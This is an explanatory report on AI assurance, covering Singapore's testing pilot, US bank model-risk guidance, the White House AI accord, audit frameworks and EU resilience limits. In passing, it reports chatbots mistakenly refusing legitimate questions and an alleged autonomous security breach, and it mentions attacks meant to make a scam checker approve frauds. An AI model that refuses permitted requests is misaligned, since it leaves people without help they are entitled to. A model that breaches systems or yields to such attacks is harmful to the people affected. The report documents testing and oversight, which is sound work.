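Singapore has put more effort into the tests. In 2022, its media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software that companies can run on their own systems. The framework covers 11 principles, including robustness and accountability. The software measures robustness, fairness and explainability, while companies complete a checklist and supply documents for principles that nobody can measure directly, such as accountability. Buscemi and colleagues divided their checks for the AI Act in much the same way.

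AI Verify would suit the hospital's sepsis model, because the software was first built for models that sort cases or predict numbers. Its report would not give the hospital a pass mark, because AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Companies use it voluntarily, usually to test their own systems, so a customer who reads the report still has to ask who chose the test data.

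The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, relies on guidance. In 2018 it published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In November 2025 it proposed fuller guidelines on managing AI risk. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to risk. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how risky the authority considers a firm. The proposal covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Five months later, American bank regulators chose to exclude both.

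### American banks and the models left out

Banks were managing the risks of statistical models long before the current interest in AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) told every bank under its supervision to guard against decisions based on wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Two other regulators issued the same text. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

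SR 26-2 calls for several of the five kinds of evidence. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, by checking whether the design makes sense and comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. In an urgent case, the bank may use the model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The bank then continues to monitor the model because customers, products and markets change. If the bank uses internal audit, the auditors examine whether these practices are rigorous and do not repeat the validation.

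The most useful idea is "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. All three conditions are necessary. The hospital's lead sepsis clinician had expertise and standing but not independence. An outside consultant might have expertise and independence but lack standing if nobody at the hospital has to respond to the findings. The guidance leaves banks considerable freedom in arranging this, since it holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

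Under the guidance, banks should match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business relies on it. They should also review models together, because separate reviews tend to miss risks that models share. For example, ten lending models that each pass validation could fail in the same month if they all use the same unemployment forecast.

A bank is also responsible for the models it buys from outside suppliers. The supplier may withhold its code and data as trade secrets, but the bank should still learn how the model works, validate it and monitor its results. The hospital is in the same position with the sepsis software. A bank that can't inspect a purchased model can at least run its own past loans through it and compare the predictions with what the borrowers did.

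The regulators limit the guidance in two ways. First, they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had previously used a threshold of $1 billion. Second, they state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could therefore not criticize a bank merely for skipping a validation, but could do so if the unvalidated model led the bank into reckless lending.

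A second footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope. SR 26-2 therefore applies to a machine learning model that a large bank uses to predict which borrowers will default. It would stop applying if the bank replaced that model with an agent that reads each application, looks up the applicant's records and recommends a decision, even though the borrowers and possible losses would be the same and the agent would be harder to validate.

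Sullivan & Cromwell correctly point out that such tools are not exempt from supervision, because banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. But those duties don't cover how to validate an agent whose answers may vary each time. American Banker reports that the guidance leaves bankers to answer many of these questions themselves. In April the regulators promised to ask for comments on generative and agentic AI soon. The request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the economic consultancy CRA.

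### Voluntary frameworks and state laws

Outside banking, the best-known American framework is NIST's, which is voluntary, but states can give it legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Such a company can use its records of following the framework as evidence in a legal dispute.

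Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that US states have concentrated on narrower subjects than the EU has, chiefly chatbots and automated decisions about people. New York City requires audits of some hiring software. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January 2026, covers the developers of the most advanced models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and describe their approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to be audited. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

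### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a commitment to external audit, but this is not a legal duty. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

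This sensible structure resembles the division of duties in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but its weakness is enforcement. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding stricter rules, which a public scandal at any of them would make more likely.

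In October the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

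The companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the audits. An auditor that helps write those standards in January would later be judging its own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has produced no findings.

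The task force's wording also changes the auditor's job. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which means examining procedures and their results. The December statement refers to an auditor to "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring is continuous, and closer to what METR's team does inside Anthropic than to an annual examination. The companies could reasonably choose either, and their reports would be hard to compare if they chose differently.

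The accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualification rules, but the question is still fair. Certifiers of management systems must meet ISO/IEC 42006 and answer to an accreditation body, while a signatory to the accord can apparently hire whomever it considers independent.

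The accord's supporters can reply that voluntary commitments arrive sooner than laws. Congress is deadlocked, and the EU has spent years on standards that are still incomplete, while the companies made dated commitments about two months after the text was signed. The text also allows that its measures may later become law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it to reporters as a start. If the auditors publish detailed findings in 2027, legislators will have practical experience to draw on.

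Until then, the companies are most likely to face consequences in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated the state's computer fraud law and argue that it is no defence that the incident was autonomous. Their claims are unproven, and a lawsuit can only begin after the harm. But if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its logs and emails, which no auditor can do under the accord.

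## How organisations apply the frameworks

Someone in the organisation has to gather evidence that it meets a law or pledge, and busy colleagues have to answer questions about that evidence. Few researchers have observed this process on real systems. In one of the fullest attempts, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an assurance framework for outside assessors and tried it on two systems. A university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance, partly funded their work.

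### The Carnegie Mellon framework

The assessor first identifies who fills each of the six roles listed earlier, from leaders to affected communities. A responsibility matrix sets these roles against the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. Each cell is for recording how much responsibility a role carries at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because these levels differ between systems. The assessor fills them in and uses the completed matrix to decide whom to question most closely, and about what.

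The assessor's questions come from an interview protocol. Everyone answers general questions about each stage, such as who should own its key decisions, and then the main questions for their role. Leaders explain how they make sure someone is accountable for monitoring, and deployers explain how they know when to roll back the model. The assessor asks the remaining questions only if time allows.

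These optional questions include how the developers handled missing values and what would cause leaders to shut the system down. For the sepsis system, the answer to the first would have revealed the rule that filled in missing blood results with averages. An assessor should move both questions to the main list for any system that relies on live data.

The third part is a maturity matrix with 41 topics. The assessor rates each topic twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). Interviews supply the process ratings, while data, code, test results and documents supply the outcome ratings. These are the outcome ratings for the two topics closest to accountability and resilience:

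| Rating | Governance and recourse | Response to harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | Affected people have no recourse, and nobody can explain a decision | Nobody can detect harm or switch the model off |
| 2. Basic | People can raise concerns, but few know how or nobody watches closely | A rollback procedure exists, perhaps untested and with no assigned roles |
| 3. Intermediate | A formal system exists, with explanations for most decisions | Automated alerts, tested rollback and defined roles |
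| 4. Industry-leading | Recourse is easy to use, with a full explanation for every decision | Real-time alerts, tested rollback, and logs of incidents and decisions |

The first topic covers explanation and redress but not consequences for whoever made a bad decision. The second gives credit for a tested rollback without setting a time limit, so a hospital that needs two days to restore an old version can earn the same rating as one that needs 90 minutes. The published matrix also mistakenly gives the modelling stage the top outcome rating when all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated".

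The last part is a report template. It lists the people interviewed and the material examined, gives an opinion on each stage and on the whole system, and recommends the steps needed to reach the next rating. The opinion uses four grades:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

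If the assessor can't rate one of a stage's topics because they lack access, the stage gets grade 1. Otherwise, the stage's grade is one more than its lowest topic rating, up to 4. The whole system gets the grade of its worst stage.

This rule stops a team from using excellent documents to make up for a missing rollback procedure. It also makes the overall grade very sensitive to a single harsh or mistaken rating. If each of the 82 ratings independently had a 99% chance of being 3 or higher, the system would have only a 44% chance of the top grade. Readers should therefore look at the individual ratings, which the template includes.

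### Two trials and six experts

The first trial involved a tool that tagged business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The firm had already withdrawn the tool, and Kim and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second trial involved a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency of similar size. The agency was still testing the tool, and the researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

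The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team hadn't adequately consulted the people the tool was meant to help. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

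Both teams had also changed over time, and the housing tool had passed through three teams. The people interviewed couldn't always explain early decisions, because they had not been there or had forgotten. This is a practical problem for accountability, because a responsibility matrix can show who holds a duty now, but that person can't justify an earlier choice if only a predecessor knew the reasons for it.

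The trials provide much weaker evidence on resilience. Kim and colleagues collected no data, model results or documents, so they could ask about a rollback procedure but not check whether it worked. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would get grade 1 for inadequate access. The tagging trial was also a lenient test of the framework, because the researchers applied a maturity matrix that the trial's own interviews had helped shape. The housing trial is more informative, but it included nobody in need of housing, and one end-user doubted that such people would understand the questions.

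Six experts gave their views on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Three had worked in large financial companies, two were lawyers at a large car company, and one was a director of a non-profit. The researchers had found them through their own contacts and referrals. Most considered the framework comprehensive and easy for professionals to learn, but one thought it too general. Some expected assessors to correct mistakes easily, while another thought mistakes could be "quite severe". One of the lawyers couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

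Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. To prove that the framework improves systems, they would need a randomised study lasting years, in which some teams used it and others kept their existing practices. They also leave the full cost to later research. They suggest reducing it by assessing projects before anyone builds them, which could have saved the firm most of what it spent on the tagging tool.

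### What runs in production pipelines

Software can collect evidence as a system runs, whereas interviews depend on memory. Machine learning operations, or MLOps, are the tools and routines engineers use to release and maintain models. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how these tools put principles such as accountability into practice. Of these studies, 29 came from a pool of 2,590 database records and the other 15 from citations and conference programmes.

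The two reviewers had difficulty selecting papers consistently. Their agreement was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full papers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set. The review therefore shows what engineers have built more reliably than it shows how common each tool is.

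| Requirement | What engineers have built into pipelines | What still depends on people and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting drift | Monitors that run beside the model and raise alerts | Deciding what an alert means and what to do |
| Tracing versions | Digital fingerprints of data, code and models | Explaining why somebody approved a version |
| Controlling releases | Rules that block a release if evidence is missing | Turning a legal duty into a rule with a threshold |
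| Fairness and explanation | Tools that measure or generate them | Keeping the results, which developers rarely log |
| Describing models and data | Prompts that remind developers to write while they code | Most of the writing, which goes out of date as the code changes |
| Human oversight | Approval steps in some pipelines | Deciding who reviews which cases, and who settles disagreements |

Drift monitoring is among the best-developed checks. One phishing detection system flagged drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Detection this fast depends on a high volume of requests. The system handles about 41,000 requests in 18 seconds, while a hospital that produces 1,000 sepsis scores a week would need about 41 weeks to produce that many.

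Release rules would suit the hospital better. A pipeline could have blocked version 5.1, which converted lactate results wrongly, until it passed a test on the hospital's own records. But someone would first have had to realise the test was needed and write the rule.

Nirujan and colleagues found that studies addressed accountability and auditability most often, and human oversight less often. This pattern makes sense only if accountability in these studies mostly means traceability. The review describes responsibility as spread among developers, data engineers, outside suppliers and users, and few studies offer a concrete way to assign it.

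For resilience, the tools are better at detecting problems than at recovering from them. Some can also act on what they detect, such as one that quarantines a model that breaks a rule and a car braking system that rejects images unlike those it was designed for. However, many of the tools are prototypes, and fewer studies followed a tool through long use in production.

Two of the reviewed studies examined what developers do in practice. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers logged training results and technical settings but rarely recorded fairness measures or performance for different groups. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than drift monitoring or checks after release. Companies often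 keep their monitoring code private, so these figures probably understate its use in business. The pattern is still plausible because a drift monitor, unlike an experiment tracker, mostly helps someone other than the developer who installs it, months later.

Organisations need to calibrate monitors as well as install them. Leest and colleagues found that badly calibrated monitors produce so many unhelpful alerts that some teams ignore them or switch them off.

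### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Outside testers have to work with whatever a company has built, as a pilot in Singapore showed in early 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and described the exercise in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). One aim was to help create a market for assurance services, which most of the testers sell.

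Every application in the pilot used at least one large language model (software that generates text) or a similar model that also handles images or sound. Nine applications were in full production, seven in limited release and one in testing. The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. They excluded checks on whether an organisation followed its procedures, so the pilot was not designed to examine accountability.

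The table covers ten of the 17 cases.

| Application | Tester | Example of a risk chosen | How the tester examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate's scam checker | Advai | Attackers make it approve frauds or knock it offline | Attacks based on knowledge of each internal step |
| Fourtitude's customer service chatbot | AIDX | Offence to Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Hostile prompts written for that setting |
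| Synapxe's health assistant | AIDX | Content that endangers a user's wellbeing | A score for blocking forbidden requests |
| MIND Interview's candidate screening | Fairly | Unfair bias | Comparison of outcomes by sex, race and both together |
| NCS's coding assistant | Parasoft | Poor or insecure code | Checks against NCS's coding and security standards |
| Standard Chartered's client email generator | PwC | Breaches of rules on investment advice | Rates of invented and contradictory statements |
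| Changi General Hospital's report summaries | Softserve | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Comparison with an expert's version |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refusals that were mistaken |
| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Inaccurate accounts of a case | Missing values and errors added to 100 ordinary queries |
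| Unique's investment research assistant | QuantPi | Irrelevant search results | Measures of retrieval accuracy |

PwC also tested an internal chatbot at the bank UOB, and Knovel tested a productivity assistant at the public agency HTX. AIDX and Aiquris examined ultra mAInds' document search. In the remaining four cases, Verify AI tested a road safety chatbot, Vulcan tested a manufacturer's knowledge bot, LatticeFlow tested a tool that gives investment insights to a European financial firm's client managers, and Resaro tested a confidential application at the drug company MSD.

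The risk category organisations chose most often was inaccuracy, which included poor robustness, followed by breaches of rules specific to the use and then unsafe content. Far fewer chose security. Recovery from failure was not one of the categories, although Checkmate was worried about being knocked offline. Resaro's damaged queries come closest to the fault injection described earlier, but they test how the assistant handles bad input, not how long it takes to recover.

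The most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding suitable test data. Even Changi General Hospital, which had past patient records, needed an expert to mark the correct answers before anyone could use the records in automatic tests. Five cases had trouble with privacy, confidentiality or security, and five with the technical connection to the application. In four, testers couldn't see enough of the application's internal steps, and in another four they struggled to get time with subject experts.

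At Changi General Hospital, Softserve tested the internal steps of an application that extracts facts from medical reports and then recommends follow-up under a standard guideline. Besides checking the final summary, Softserve compared the extracted facts with an expert's list and worked out what the guideline would recommend from those facts. With these extra checks, testers can tell whether a wrong recommendation arose because the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. A similar check between the laboratory feed and the sepsis model would have exposed the faulty unit conversion directly.

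Most testers used a second language model to grade the answers, because people can't read thousands of them. The AI Verify Foundation warns that human experts need to check these graders carefully. One reason, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, is Bena and colleagues' finding that a grader can give a different grade when the same examples appear in a different order. An average score can also hide a serious error. If a grader gives every fact equal weight, a summary can score well and still report the wrong number of polyps from a colonoscopy.

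Testers had little time left to run the tests, and most used a few hundred cases. Three hundred independent cases without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 1%, which may be acceptable for an office assistant but not for medical advice. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, far more than the 10,000 or so that Guardrails AI's co-founder estimates in a guest article in the report. Ten thousand prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure.

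The pilot shows that outsiders can test working applications within weeks. It doesn't show how many of those applications were accurate or safe, because the organisers didn't ask for the test results. In its successor, a permanent testing programme, participants must publish limited details of their methods and difficulties, but not the results, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview*. This makes companies more willing to take part, but leaves customers unable to compare products.

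Participants also asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Singapore has since produced a testing standard intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Standard test methods don't remove the need to adapt content to each setting, though. Fourtitude tested a customer service chatbot again in the new programme, this time with Dynamo AI, and concluded that the filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs can't simply be copied from one setting to another (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026*).

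### Certificates and working hours

Adoption of management systems should be easier to count, because certifiers issue a certificate each time. *ISO Survey 2024* (Global STD, 2025), an infographic from a company that sells certification, gives totals for 16 standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). It gives no total for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, which was still new in 2024. The specific rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers were not published until July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), so certifiers that issued certificates before then could not yet have been checked against the final rules.

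Even a full count of AI certificates would not show how many systems they cover, because one certificate could cover a single model or a company's entire range. Similarly, the 96,709 information security certificates cover 179,877 sites.

Announcements by individual companies are easier to find, but many come from firms with something to sell. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certification in August and offered to share the experience with clients. The firm had to pass an audit, but unlike a hospital, it also had a commercial reason to seek the certificate. Early adoption by advisers is therefore a poor guide to how many of their clients will follow.

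The Singapore pilot gives a more useful estimate of how much work testing takes. Many of its cases took a total of 50 to 100 hours, shared between the organisation and the tester over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. Computing costs appear to have been small. These figures come from an organiser that promotes testing, and they cover short exercises with small test sets. By comparison, METR's study of Anthropic would come to about 1,100 hours if each full-time post meant 40 hours a week. The Carnegie Mellon interviews took only 11 to 22 hours if each person was interviewed once, but that excludes preparation, analysis and any examination of the system.

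The AI Verify Foundation reports that organisations underestimate how much they will need from subject experts, who help choose which risks to test, identify the correct answers, check the automatic graders and interpret the results. A hospital that sets aside 100 hours to test its sepsis alert should therefore reserve a good part of them for its own clinicians and laboratory staff.

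## Can resilience have a general pass mark?

The clinicians and laboratory staff who help test the sepsis alert will have to decide how quickly it must recover from a failure. The hospital itself chose the 60-minute limit in the earlier tests. Some people want a law or standard to set such limits for everyone. Otherwise a provider can allow itself six hours, and an authority that wants to fine it must persuade a court that six hours was too long. Others think no single limit can be right, because the harm from an outage depends on what the system is for, whom it affects and what the people around it can do while it is down.

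### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The original 2021 proposal, which *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) reproduces, added "in the light of their intended purpose". The final article lacks those words, but Article 8 applies much the same test to every requirement for high-risk systems, along with the state of the art. A sepsis alert may therefore need a higher level than software that sorts CVs, and the level may rise as methods improve, but neither test specifies it as a number.

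Under the second paragraph of Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) is an early attempt to supply some for language models, and links Article 15 to existing tests of robustness and consistency. These tests can show which of two models handles changed inputs better, but Article 15 sets no minimum score.

The fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The 2021 proposal required them to "be resilient". The new wording can be stricter or weaker, depending on how an authority reads it. In an earlier test, the sepsis software took 160 minutes to clear its backlog after a four-hour fault, and it could have recovered faster by processing the newest results first. On a strict reading, the provider breaks the rule because a faster recovery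 was possible, even if the delay harms nobody. A lenient reading would allow a design that can't recover in under six hours, because the rule would only require the best that design can do.

The lenient reading is hard to defend, since the first paragraph still requires an appropriate level. The strict reading raises the question of cost. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks providers whether computing costs or other legal requirements limit their system's robustness. Those factors often will, and Article 15 doesn't specify how expensive an improvement must be before it no longer counts as "possible".

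Buscemi and colleagues read the article as also covering safe recovery from failures. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which fits this reading, but it sets no recovery time. The paragraph calls for organisational measures as well as technical ones, so nurses who check patients by hand during an outage could count towards overall resilience.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish robustness from cybersecurity by whether the disturbance is intended. They place unintended disturbances under robustness in Article 15(4) and deliberate ones under cybersecurity in Article 15(5), which requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses.

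The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply in a hospital. If the laboratory feed freezes, the sepsis software receives the same old results whether a cable failed or an intruder tampered with the server, and the patients are in the same danger. Yet the system must be "as resilient as possible" against the cable failure and simply "resilient" against the tampering, with security measures that suit the circumstances and risks. The hospital may not learn the cause for days. Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include unintended events.

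Machine learning researchers usually call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats scores under attack algorithms mainly as evidence of cybersecurity. A provider could therefore submit those scores as proof of robustness, and its file might contain nothing about faults such as broken cables. A recovery limit for the sepsis system should start from the effect of a fault and apply regardless of the cause.

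### The case for limits that depend on context

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An assessor must first decide what has to stay stable. For a children's video filter, it is the share of approved videos that are harmless, even if the filter also blocks many good ones. A shop may care more about the share of thieves it catches and accept more false alarms. The assessor must then decide which disturbances the system has to withstand, which depends on its use, data and model type. The tolerable loss of performance also depends on context, and is smaller where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions.

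They support the argument with two published studies of medical image classifiers. One model detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American images. Both models are neural networks, but the tests have almost nothing in common.

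This comparison gives more reason to test the two models differently than to set them different limits. Both studies used the same score to measure how well the model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the disturbance, so a regulator could in principle cap the fall in that score for both. The contrast also partly reflects what each team chose to study. The kidney model's training and test slides also came from different sources, so its assessor would have good reason to examine that change alongside the attacks.

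Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. A general standard would set shared principles and terms, and standards for each field would list the likely disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, where providers could suggest new methods and report their experience. The repository would point to suitable benchmarks and to sandboxes, which are test environments that authorities supervise.

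The layers would help a sepsis provider choose its tests, and the repository could change faster than a formal standard. However, the providers' contributions would be for information only, so following one would bring no presumption of conformity. The proposal also doesn't explain how to set a threshold for a given field, and much of the experience used to set it would come from providers. If most of them reported that six hours was normal, that could become recommended practice.

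### Two hospitals with the same model

Suppose a city hospital and a rural hospital install the same sepsis software. Each has 50 sepsis cases a week, as before, or about 0.3 an hour, and the alert normally catches 80% of them. When the server crashes, scoring stops, a warning appears at once and nurses start checking patients by hand. A hand check catches 70% of cases. The city hospital has enough nurses to check every patient, but the rural hospital has enough to check only 40%.

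If f is the share of patients that nurses can check and t is the number of hours without scores, the average number of additional missed cases is

M = 0.3 × t × (0.8 − 0.7f)

| Time without scores | City hospital (f = 1) | Rural hospital (f = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 90 minutes | 0.045 | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 0.12 | 0.62 |

An hour without scores does about five times as much harm at the rural hospital as at the city one. Suppose both hospitals accept at most 0.15 additional missed cases per crash, or about one additional missed case every seven crashes. The city hospital can then go five hours without scores, and the rural one 58 minutes. A general limit of four hours would allow about four times the accepted harm at the rural hospital, while a general limit of one hour would fail software that is adequate for the city hospital.

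Supporters of a general limit can reasonably reply that it should be set for the formula's worst case, in which nurses can check nobody and the ceiling is 37 minutes. That limit would protect patients at any hospital with these numbers of patients and cases, however few nurses it had, and an inspector could enforce it by timing alone. If the provider can meet it by adding a cheap second server, arguing about staffing is a waste of time. But a hospital with five times as many patients would need a limit of seven and a half minutes, and at some point meeting a shorter limit costs more than an extra nurse.

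Staffing matters much less before the warning appears. If the server crashes and no warning appears, nobody at either hospital knows to start checking by hand, and both miss about 0.24 additional cases an hour. A nurse with time to spare might still notice a patient getting worse, so the city hospital keeps a small advantage. Even so, the five-minute limit for warnings could reasonably apply to both hospitals, while the recovery limit needs an adjustment for staffing.

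A provider could make that adjustment in its instructions. Article 13 of the Act already requires those instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. For a system that takes 90 minutes to recover, the formula means that nurses must be able to check at least two thirds of patients. The rural hospital would see before buying that it falls short of that minimum, and could ask for a faster system or arrange more cover.

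A standard that limits the harm from each crash would also have to limit how often the system crashes. If each crash lasts 90 minutes, and the city hospital's server crashes every month while the rural hospital's crashes once a year, the city hospital misses about 0.54 additional cases a year and the rural one about 0.23. The city hospital, which is better staffed, passes the test for each crash but does more harm over the year.

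### How far the European standards have got

Harmonised standards are the most likely place for any such limit. European Commission officials check each standard before it is cited in the Official Journal, and their checklist supports the case for numerical limits. It requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. A formula could meet these requirements as well as a fixed limit could, if two assessors with the same facts would get the same answer. The checklist also calls for requirements on the product instead of on a company's competence or resources. This suggests that a standard could require the provider to publish the formula but could hardly specify how many nurses a hospital must employ.

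The committee responsible, JTC 21, has made uneven progress. It has finished the quality management standard, EN 18286. It had already put CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) out for comment when it registered a separate project on robustness.

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Finished, and in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 |
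| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public comment ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to Lithuania's standards body |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | CEN has a scope for this part; the listing gives no dates |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | CEN registered the project on 4 August 2026 |

Older pages about these documents can mislead because the parts of prEN 18229 appear to have changed numbers. Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness, and an old listing from Serbia's standards institute shows that a comment period on it closed in January 2026. One catalogue entry for CEN's Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes a standard on transparency, so a provider that orders the draft by its title may receive the wrong document.

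The robustness project probably inherits text from the old Part 2, but it has little time. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). EN 18286 took a year to get from public comment to the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for comment by December 2026 to be ready for the first high-risk duties in December 2027, or by August 2027 to be ready for the medical device duties in August 2028.

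This order of progress fits the view that general rules for robustness are hard to write. Most companies can follow the same procedure for approving a change, but they can't all use the same recovery time. Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The delay is still weak evidence, because committees run late for many reasons, and splitting one part into two gives the new project a recent date.

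The cybersecurity draft comes closer to a pass mark. According to the summary listed by the German standards body DIN, it is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal, but somebody still has to set that goal. A different working group is responsible for robustness, so the two groups could set different limits for the same frozen laboratory feed. DIN's *Information technology* records that work on ISO/IEC TS 25864, the international specification for assessing resilience, began in February 2026. The specification could provide a common way to measure recovery, but would create no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted and cited it.

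### Who chooses the number

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law but can't dictate the technical content of one that meets it. If standards prove inadequate, the Commission may write its own common specifications, though it had no plans to do so in February 2026. In practice, the committee's members will decide whether the standard includes a recovery limit and what it is.

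The public can find out little about the experts who write the standards. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and their internal platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that large technology companies dominate the work and that independent experts are outnumbered and short of money. The group then complained to the Ombudsman.

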